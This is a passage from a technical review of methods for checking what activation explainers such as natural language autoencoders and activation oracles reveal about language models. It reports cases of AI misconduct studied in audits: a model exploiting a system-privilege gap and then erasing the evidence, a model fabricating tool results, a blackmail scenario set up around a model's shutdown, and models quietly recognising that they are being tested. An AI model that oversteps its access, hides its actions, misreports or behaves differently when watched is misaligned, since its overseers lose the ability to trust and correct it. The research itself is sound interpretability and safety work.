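Li and colleagues applied this control to tests from earlier evaluations of explainers. Answering a test question requires a fact about something mentioned in the input, such as a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays. The text-only model received the input and the question but no activations. The table shows accuracy averaged over six kinds of fact.

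| Model | LatentQA explainer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, and asked an ordinary Llama to answer from the reconstruction. Its score also averaged 0.64, so reconstructing the input could alone account for the explainer's score. They conclude that these tests can show whether activations preserve the input, but not whether an explainer reveals anything else about the target. They don't conclude that explainers are useless, and they call for tests of knowledge that only the target has.

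There seems to be no direct reply to the study. The best counterexample to generalizing its findings is the secret-word results for NLAs described earlier, because those verbalizers reported words that only the target models had learned to hide.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applied a text-only control to the harder question of why a reasoning model is about to abandon its current approach. The researchers used Qwen3-32B to generate 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems and chose points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. At one such point, the oracle received activations only from the tokens "-4006." just before the model changed approach.

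About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the answers that a language model could also give from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points. In a separate comparison, a text-only model got none of 181 cases right from the probed tokens alone, and 51 when it also had the user's prompt.

The remaining 5% is the most likely to contain answers based on the activations, but some of it could be luck. Arithmetic solutions go wrong in a limited number of ways, so an oracle that often outputs "sign error" will sometimes be right. Repeating the questions with activations from other problems would show how many correct answers to expect by chance.

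The strength of the text-only reader also matters. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle matched a text-only Qwen3-8B when given about 20 activations and outperformed it when given 50. A stronger reader might have erased that advantage. Bauer and colleagues also briefly tried a text-only model that was trained on the oracle's objective and could read everything the target had read. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they consider the experiment too preliminary to be strong evidence.

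In theory, a good reader of the transcript should do better than an explainer on questions about the transcript. The target computes the activation from the transcript, and the explainer writes its description from the activation. Each step can lose information about the transcript but can't add any. Denamganaï found a large loss in practice. A judge that read the whole transcript had a gain of 92% to 100% at picking the true account, compared with 12% for descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, about 25% for those from the Gemma-3-12B NLA, and 19% for an activation oracle's answers.

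An explainer is more useful when the transcript doesn't settle the question. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, using a rerun without the hint to determine whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a judge could recover little of the information from them.

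### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest text-only comparison, using behaviours that nobody planted. The researchers looked for unexpected answers to mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

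Each test item was a claim that a specific edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. A language-model agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, the agent could also query one interpretability tool up to five times. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

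| Available to the agent | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. Changing the number of queries or token positions made no real difference, and the tools didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B either.

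The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of edits that had no effect. Most of the information in the clues was already visible in the transcript.

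Some descriptions were misleading. In one transcript, Gemma called a tool for the streaming service Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of another tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. When the agent worked without the NLA, it noticed that the name came from the other tool's default.

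The explainers could have used the activations and still produced this result. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Implanted quirks are also easier to detect, because they often appear as content that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually some feature of the prompt, which looks unremarkable in a description.

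Auditors more often ask what a model believed than which edit would change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about belief often imply a prediction. "The model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. They treat causal claims from these tools as suggestive, and note that most published audit case studies lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript.

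One comparison of this kind covered four case studies from the original NLA work. Older Claude models were given a description of each odd behaviour, without its cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For the case in which a model replied in the wrong language, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed the published cause, faulty translated training data, first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 guessed it first in three of ten and within its first three guesses in six. For each of the four behaviours, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

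This weakens the argument that only an NLA could have pointed to the faulty data. It casts less doubt on the descriptions themselves, which were right about the language in each transcript. The people who described the behaviours also knew the answers and may have unintentionally selected the details that mattered.

### Same tokens after different text

A text-only model and an explainer can agree for different reasons. Researchers can test whether an explainer responds to the activation at all by keeping the tokens fixed and changing what came before them, so that only the activations differ.

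The tests of the public Qwen3 oracles included 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its area. The researchers collected 54 neutral fragments of reasoning that fitted both versions of a problem, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle was used to classify whether the model was missing information, and it gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing.

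On this question, the oracle's answer came almost entirely from something other than the difference between the activations, possibly the visible fragment, the wording of the question or a default answer. The target's activations may also not have encoded the fact that information was missing, which would have left the oracle nothing to report. A linear probe trained on other problem pairs could help distinguish this case from one in which the oracle missed a difference that was present.

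A changed answer is encouraging but can still come from text inversion. The researchers found this when they edited 15 solutions in which the oracle had correctly explained why the target was about to backtrack. They introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and left the probed tokens unchanged. Many of the edits made the target stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason. When the oracle did update its answer correctly, it always repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens.

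In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The probed tokens, ". Wait,", were the same in both. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to digits, as it should have, but the words "units digit" came right before the probed tokens in the edited version. The oracle had used the activation, but perhaps only to recover those two words.

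A stricter version would put the edit much earlier and make sure no later text mentions its consequence. It would also need to rerun the target several times to confirm that the edit changed the reason for backtracking. Steering tests avoid the problem more directly by changing the activation without changing any text.

Bauer and colleagues included a same-token test in AObench and report that their new training recipe significantly improved results on it. They also tried rewarding an oracle for changing its answer when the context changed, and for other qualities such as specificity. Some scores rose and others fell. An oracle can earn a reward for changing its answer by changing it in any way, so the reward also has to depend on correctness.

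### Shuffled labels

The warm start itself offers a way to measure how much an explainer uses activations. Train one copy on the correct pairs of activations and teacher texts, and another on the same texts shuffled among the activations. The second copy can learn the teacher's vocabulary, layout and favourite topics, but the activation tells it nothing about which text to write. The difference in loss,

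$$G = L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{correct}},$$

therefore measures how much the activation helps the first copy predict its label. For ideal learners, it equals the mutual information between activation and text, the average amount that knowing one reveals about the other.

Suppose the losses are 1.60 and 1.40 nats per token. Over 120 tokens, the gap adds up to 24 nats, enough to pick one text out of about 26 billion equally likely ones. The remaining loss of 1.40 nats per token is much larger than the gap, but it includes every unpredictable choice of wording, so a loss on its own is weak evidence of whether an explainer has learned to read activations.

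Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several values for the constant that scales each activation for the verbalizer, which is sensitive to this scaling, and chose the value that gave the largest gap. It was usually close to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer. They caution that large constants also change the loss at the start of training, which makes the comparison less clean. The losses should also be measured on new texts, because a model can memorize shuffled pairs if it trains on them long enough.

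A variant takes less compute because it needs no second training run. It gives the finished explainer the wrong activations and measures how much less probable the correct texts become. This gap can overstate the information in the activation, since a wrong activation both removes evidence for the correct text and adds evidence for another. A gap of zero is still informative, because an explainer that ignores its activations always has a gap of zero.

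The same comparison works for a single claim. The auditor samples descriptions of the activation being tested and of many others, then counts how often the claim appears in each set. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Frequency for this activation | Average frequency for others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about a Norwegian ferry | 12% | 0.04% | 300 |
| The model suspects a trap | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |

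The explainer makes the claim about a trap nearly as often when it is given other activations, so the claim is probably a habit. The comparison should include activations from other conversations about blackmail in which the target has no reason for suspicion. If the other activations all came from recipes, the claim would look highly specific to the blackmail conversation, even if the explainer had simply learned from its teacher to write about traps whenever blackmail came up.

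For the same reason, a large gap $G$ doesn't rule out bias from the teacher. The gap measures how well the explainer connects activations with labels, whether or not the labels are right, so a selective habit, such as calling only legal texts tense, increases it.

### Explainers with different warm starts

Agreement between explainers is more informative when they are prone to different errors. Suppose an explainer reports deception for 90% of activations that represent it and for 30% of those that don't. One report of deception then triples the odds that the activation represents it. If a second explainer has the same error rates but errs independently, two such reports multiply the odds by nine. If both explainers inherited the same bias and always err together, the second report adds no evidence and the odds are still only tripled.

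Two explainers trained with the same recipe but different seeds are unlikely to make independent errors, because they were trained to imitate the same texts. Explainers with different teachers should share fewer errors, and an explainer trained on token prediction does not learn from a teacher's interpretations. Any two explainers may still contain the same knowledge if both started as copies of the target model.

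Nobody seems to have published a claim-by-claim comparison of this kind. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs all had the same teacher. Denamganaï applied an NLA and an oracle to the same conversations, but compared each with the truth rather than with the other. The closest precedent is by Bersia and Gaintseva, whose oracles differed only in the source of their training activations. When those oracles read the same model, their disagreement about the word "leaf" revealed a blind spot that resampling would not have found.

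A small model such as Qwen2.5-7B would be enough for a first experiment. The team would train NLAs with four warm starts and two seeds of each:

- Claude's texts, written with the existing prompt
- texts by another company's model, written with the same prompt
- Claude's literal summaries, with no mention of what a model might be thinking
- the last 64 tokens of the source text, with no teacher

All eight would use the same reconstruction stage and test activations. Two descriptions can agree by chance, so the team would also count how often descriptions of different activations make the same claim and use that rate as the baseline.

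| Which NLAs make the claim | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Most NLAs from all four warm starts | The activation, or knowledge and assumptions that all of them share |
| Both seeds of one warm start and no others | That warm start, or something the others never learned to mention |
| A single NLA | Chance in training or sampling |

The second row is harder to interpret because an NLA can omit content that is present in the activation. Tests with injected concepts or secret words would show which NLAs can report a given kind of content. The NLA trained on quotations might rarely mention beliefs, so the absence of beliefs from its explanations would be only weak evidence that the activation contains none.

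Building the explainer on a different base model would reduce the problem of shared knowledge, if that model could read the target's activations. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral explainer on Llama's activations, and it scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of fact, while a Llama explainer scored between 0.41 and 0.84. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* had more success with a linear map from Qwen2.5's activation space to Gemma-3's. Gemma's verbalizer then described individual sparse autoencoder feature directions from Qwen, and its descriptions reliably followed the features' meanings. Such directions may be easier to translate than whole activations.

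It is unclear how much an explainer gains from being a copy of its target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama each explained themselves better than they explained each other. In a study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about each target, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may need more training data on such varied tasks. These models predicted behaviour from transcripts and received no separate activations, so the result can't show whether activation explainers benefit from being copies of their targets.

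Explainers can also easily lose their independence from each other during training. Bauer and colleagues suggest writing questions for future oracles from topics that recur across many NLA samples of the same activation. This could produce better questions than LatentQA does, but it would also train the oracle to treat the NLA's tendencies as correct. If both tools later flagged a model as suspicious, an auditor would have to count the two results as one piece of evidence.

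## Checking a report by reconstruction and by intervention

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, NLA explanations of its activations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows an auditor that the model removed something, but not why. Replacing the activation or comparing several explainers could show that the claim about purpose depends on the activation, but the claim could still be wrong. To test it, an auditor needs an experiment whose result would differ if the model had another purpose.

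### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is not an intervention experiment. In one of their examples, a description claims that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. If so, the second clause can be true, false or missing without affecting the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

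A false account of what the activation does can score well here even though every word keeps its ordinary meaning. This differs from the relabelling argument, in which words exchange their meanings.

Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that a clause with no effect on the reconstruction is an extreme case. Words about purpose can change the reconstruction, and a true clause may well bring it closer to the original activation. But a false clause that brought it equally close would earn the same reward.

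The cycle-consistent oracle for Qwen3-8B, for example, often changed names and objects, yet its reconstructor matched 95.7% of the descriptions to the right activation. That reconstructor had trained alongside the oracle and could have learned what the oracle's usual mistakes meant. Lek and colleagues instead gave an outside model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only the explanation and had it choose the source text's real continuation from ten candidates. The table shows the results for Anthropic's released NLAs.

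| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims the source text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Knowing the topic might be enough to choose a continuation, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of closely related texts with different answers. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. In the NLAs they trained themselves, the matching explanation made the right answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the other text's explanation did. After the warm start alone, the factor was about 2 to 3. Reconstruction training therefore added text-specific information to the explanations, even as the share of unsupported claims grew.

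Denamganaï explains that an explanation can contain many false claims and still single out the right account of a conversation, if its true claims are the ones that distinguish that account from the alternatives. An auditor therefore can't use a good overall score to decide which sentences to believe.

### What the tests on single claims found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide the main evidence that a claim's effect on reconstruction has some relation to its truth. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge its claims about each text. They then deleted individual claims and measured the rise in reconstruction error. The error rose more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. They regard the reconstructor as only a weak verifier of single claims because the results were noisy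 on individual transcripts.

Šekrst and Geld interpret this ordering as evidence that the score measures how close a claim is to the text rather than whether it is true. If the score measured truth, they argue, it would penalize related and unrelated false claims equally. The two interpretations are hard to separate for claims about a text's subject, because a related falsehood usually includes some truth. An NLA that names the wrong collection of Korean records, for example, is still right about the country and the kind of source. The deletion experiment included no claims about purpose, where the difference matters more because a false claim may use almost the same words as the true one.

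Even when a claim is about the input text, a large rise in error after deleting it doesn't show that it is true. The reconstructor of the Qwen3.6-27B NLA discussed earlier relied heavily on names and numbers that were mostly false. Deletion is more useful for finding unsupported claims, since if removing a claim doesn't change the error, a high FVE gives no reason to believe it.

The type of claim is a better guide. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text supported claims about themes, such as "historical records", more often than claims about specific details. This is partly because themes are broad, and "historical records" fits many more texts than any one name does. Repeating the count with descriptions of other texts from the same collection would show how often a theme is right by chance.

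Checking whether a claim recurs across neighbouring tokens is most useful for finding invented names. The verbalizer writes each description separately, so an invented name can change from one token to the next, but a stock interpretation such as "avoiding detection" could recur throughout a cleanup even if it were wrong.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE slightly, and the loss did not grow during training, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a convention based on meaning, such as writing "James" for any man with a short English name, would survive translation.

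Two other kinds of rewriting lowered FVE substantially. One compressed each description to two or three sentences, which removes information. The other removed contradictory claims to make the descriptions coherent. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so the second drop suggests that the reconstructor was getting information from some false claims, although the rewriting may have removed true ones too.

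All this evidence concerns claims about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that it doesn't cover claims about the model's thinking. The fabrication test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* comes closer to checking those claims. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a fact or status without admitting it. A judge then looked for signs in the NLA's descriptions that Qwen knew the information was untrue, such as the phrase "mock license records".

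The researchers know that the information is invented, which an auditor usually wouldn't know, but they don't know whether Qwen represented it as invented. A verbalizer could have recovered the failed tool call from the activation and inferred that the information was invented. The results also varied too much between training seeds for the researchers to use them to compare NLAs.

### Editing a description to steer the model

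Šekrst and Geld prefer tests in which researchers change the internal state and predict what the model will do. Their example of a good test is an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of the feature would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

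An NLA offers a way to run such a test with a text editor. The auditor changes a claim in the description $z$ to get an edited description $z'$, and the reconstructor turns both into vectors. The difference between them is the steering direction:

$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z') - \hat{h}(z)$$

The software then adds this direction to the target model's activation at the same token and layer:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

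The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes much of what they have in common, including shared errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot. In the description of the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At strengths of 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". They put the success rate at roughly 50%, because some completions were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

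A stricter version replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure on Opus therefore doesn't show that the description was wrong, since the plan may have been at another layer or spread over several tokens.

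In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a reward function that favored even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd integer. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but without the system prompt it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of one token in the system prompt, averaged the resulting differences, and added the average at that token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

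Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief Opus held before it chose a number. They also report that the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem replicable through the public API. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers incur a penalty. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

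The weaker reading is safer because the experiment did not test the framing of the content as something the model "knows" or "believes". The edit changed the content itself, whether even numbers bring a reward or a penalty, and the answers shifted accordingly. A test of the framing would hold the content fixed and compare two edited descriptions, one attributing the reward to the model's beliefs and the other to the wording of the prompt. If both had the same effect on the model's answers, the test would give no reason to prefer "believes".

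The result may also have a simpler explanation. The user had asked for an odd number, so a vector that made Opus more obedient would increase odd answers even if it conveyed nothing about even numbers. Asking for any integer, with the reward function still in place, would distinguish the two explanations. Obedience would then favour neither odd nor even numbers, but a penalty for even numbers should still make them rarer.

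### Whether an edit tests the original claim

An edit can succeed even if the claim it replaces was false. If the verbalizer had invented the reward, the reconstructor would still produce different vectors for a text about rewards and one about penalties, and adding the difference might still discourage even numbers. To check for this, the researchers could add the same difference vector in a conversation with no reward function. If even numbers became rarer by the same amount there, the idea came from the vector, and the experiment would be weak evidence of what Opus had represented before the edit.

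Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a better-controlled experiment on a different behaviour, reasoning models' habit of stopping to check their work. The NLA was for Qwen3-1.7B, and its descriptions ended with a prediction of the next text. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one of two templates. In the continue edit, the predicted text was a sentence such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows", and in the doubt edit it was "Wait, let me double-check that". Vitenko added the vector from each edit once, at a paragraph break, with a strength of 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt.

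| Position of the break | Nothing added | Doubt edit | Continue edit | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" | 96.5% | 96.7% | 74.2% | 94.1% |

Each edit changed the model's behaviour in the direction of its meaning, and the random vector had little effect. This was visible only at low strength, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. An auditor who used only one strong edit could mistake a general disturbance for confirmation of the report.

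Vitenko points out that the experiments don't show whether the verbalizer's description is necessary. The reconstructor might produce an equally good direction from handwritten texts about checking and continuing. In that case, a successful edit would show that the reconstructor can turn words into useful directions, but not that the verbalizer reads activations correctly.

The verbalizer used the word "Wait" in 43.6% of its descriptions of paragraph breaks followed by "Wait", and in 1.7% of its descriptions of breaks before ordinary paragraphs. It also invented details. One description correctly reported that the model had found a contradiction, but supported this with a sentence that wasn't in the model's reasoning. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) was only 0.304 on activations from reasoning, compared with 0.632 on web and chat text, so edits can steer a model even where reconstruction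 is poor.

A failed edit is weak evidence against a claim. Five paraphrases of the continue template produced directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.754 (an angle of about 41 degrees), so an edit's wording matters a good deal. Vitenko also averaged the doubt edit over 35 points in one solution, but the resulting direction did not reliably add doubt. Reversing the averaged continue direction did add doubt, almost doubling the number of doubtful paragraphs at a strength of 0.25. The two averaged directions were nearly at right angles, so edits with opposite meanings in English need not produce opposite directions in the model.

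Šekrst and Geld suggest sorting the clauses of an explanation by editing them. If changing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support that clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause predicts. They also suggest reporting what identifies the activation separately from what explains it.

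For the Mythos Preview cleanup, an auditor could change "to avoid detection" to "to leave the system tidy" in the explanation and steer the model with that edit. If the original claim is right, the steered model might be more willing to mention what it had done. The auditor should write down that prediction before the run, try several wordings, and compare the result with those from a random vector and an unrelated edit. The auditor should also test the same edit on an ordinary cleanup with nothing to hide, where it should have much less effect. If the effect were the same there, the test would show that the edit makes the model more open about its actions, but it would provide no evidence about the model's motive.

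### Agreement with other interpretability methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and sparse autoencoder features, but they caution that agreement is hard to measure because NLA claims are often more specific than the features. For instance, a "Russia" feature fits both a claim that the user is Russian and a claim that the text is a translation from Russian. The feature supports the connection to Russia that both claims share, but it doesn't show which claim is correct.

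Sparse autoencoders don't produce text, so people or language models have to name their features. They usually look for what the most strongly activating texts have in common, and the label may describe something that merely occurs alongside what the feature represents. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out that a feature's role also depends on how it affects the model's output, which activating texts don't reveal. If the language model that writes the labels shares the teacher's assumptions, the two methods can also agree on a mistaken interpretation.

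A missing sparse autoencoder feature is not strong evidence against an NLA's claim. In the audit of the biased Claude Haiku 3.5, the sparse autoencoder had been trained only on generic text. It revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias. The NLA's explanations did mention that bias, which was the motive the researchers had trained into the model.

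For the rigged calculator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus 4.6 read the problem, before the tool returned 492. The model's answer drew on both its own earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on its own result. This is good evidence that the model had already calculated 491. It doesn't show whether the references to deception in the NLA's description are correct, because the graph traces numbers and not the model's motive.

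Attribution graphs also rest on assumptions. This one relies on the labels of its sparse autoencoder features and on effects estimated from gradients. The graph in the Dallas experiment described a substitute network trained to imitate Haiku 3.5. Šekrst and Geld note that the final test was still partly independent of the substitute, because Haiku itself produced "Sacramento".

### Example texts that the target model can check

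De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, avoid descriptions altogether. They train a language model to write an example text that produces a chosen direction in the target model's activations. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. To check an example, anyone can run the target model on it once and compare the activations with the direction. If $v$ is the direction and $h_t(x)$ the activation at token $t$ of text $x$, the score is

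$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The target model stays frozen throughout training, so unlike a reconstructor, it can't adapt to a private code.

In one test, the target model read a passage about a woman who kept a ration book in a drawer after the letters stopped coming. The passage never mentioned a war. The MAEM, given the activation at the final full stop, wrote about a woman who wouldn't speak of the war a man hadn't returned from.

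The MAEM starts as a copy of the target model, here Qwen3.6-27B, and has a supervised warm start. Some warm-start examples pair an activation with the text before it. Others pair a sparse autoencoder direction with the corpus passages that activate it most. No teacher model writes interpretations, so the MAEM can't learn a teacher's ideas about how models think. It still learns to recover text, much as an oracle does from token prediction. The corpus and the autoencoder determine which examples it learns from.

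Reinforcement learning then rewards the score directly, with no KL penalty to keep the MAEM near its warm start. However, the MAEM can improve only on texts that it sometimes writes. It was trained on English web text, but in 12 of 21 other languages and domains, including code and mathematics, it beat a search through ten million tokens of the relevant corpus.

The MAEM's examples still show signs of narrowness. Eight examples for one feature contained the equivalent of about 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for a corpus search and 2.0 for an NLA. Feature descriptions based on MAEM examples matched only 38% of the passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The MAEM also failed to activate about 11% of features in eight attempts, and failed far more often on features for lists and tables than on those for topics.

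De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the low diversity to a reward that depends only on the single best text. The warm start may also contribute, but how much is unknown because they didn't compare the supervised and reinforcement stages at equal compute. Training MAEMs from different warm starts with the same reward would measure its effect.

The comparison with an NLA for the same model depends on the task:

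| Test | MAEM | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the concept behind a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Identify a behaviour behind a steering vector | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| Name the unstated concept in a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% |
| Name the unstated intermediate fact in a question | 50.0% | 81.5% |

In the first two tests, a judge chose from ten options, and the differences were not statistically significant. In the last two, the right word had to appear somewhere in eight outputs, which favours the NLA because its outputs were about four times as long. When a judge corrected for false matches, there was no significant difference on short passages, but the NLA still did better on intermediate facts.

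The forward pass confirms that a text moves the target model in a certain direction, but a person still has to decide what that direction means. The researchers caution that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. They gave the MAEM an activation from a test transcript in which emails describe a plan to wipe an AI assistant called Alex, and it wrote "I need to identify potential allies: anyone I can trust". This could reflect a plan forming in the target model, or only the target model's understanding of Alex's situation. In another experiment, the MAEM named a topic in 57.1% of cases after a prompt merely mentioned it, but in 23.8% after a prompt told the target model to focus on it, so the MAEM may mostly pick up what the prompt makes prominent.

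An auditor can at least test how much the first person matters by rewriting the example so that a character in a novel is looking for allies, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and running the target model on both versions. If the scores were about equal, the example would give no reason to think that the model has a plan rather than an understanding of the story. If the first-person version scored clearly higher, and several other rewrites had ruled out an effect of wording, the auditor would have a reason to investigate further.

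## Worked example: reports that a model knows it is being tested

A safety test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual without saying that it recognized the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness is an important use of NLAs because the result affects how far auditors can trust their other tests.

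One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. The NLA's explanations, however, included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

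### The measurement

To find out how common such reports are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. A grader model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and one that did was enough to flag the transcript. Another grader checked whether Opus 4.6 itself had said it suspected a test.

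Anthropic applied this to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. By comparison, the grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

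Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have been right about the topic. But a flag can evidently mean that the text discusses tests, not that the model suspects it is being tested.

The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA reported it, and even the explanations of tokens next to the voiced suspicion did not mention it. A low rate of reported suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

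### How small errors add up over 50 tokens

Suppose an explanation wrongly mentions a test with probability $p$, independently at each token. The chance that a transcript gets flagged is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

| Explanations that mention a test | Transcripts flagged | Observed for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 4% | Claude Code |
| 0.10% | 5% | |
| 0.2% | 9.5% | |
| 0.35% | 16% | Destructive coding test |
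| 0.6% | 26% | SWE-bench Verified |

A habit that added about one mention of a test per thousand explanations would more than double the rate on coding traffic. The 5% line is especially fragile because it differs from the observed 4% by only about one explanation in 5,000.

Tokens in real transcripts are not independent, because one conversation about evaluations can produce many explanations that mention evaluations. When these mentions cluster, the same overall rate results in fewer flagged transcripts than the formula predicts. The 4% is also uncertain, because it comes from 2 flags in 50 transcripts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. The rate for SWE-bench Verified is well above that range, but an evaluation with a rate just over 5% may not differ from coding traffic.

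The grader can also make mistakes. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. But a grader that wrongly flagged 3% of explanations would flag 78% of transcripts, so this one must wrongly flag far fewer than 3% of explanations on coding traffic. Its error rate could still be higher on exam questions. The researchers found it hardest to distinguish explanations that refer to a benchmark from those that merely describe a task's format.

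### Three ways of changing the model's suspicion

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make that belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly.

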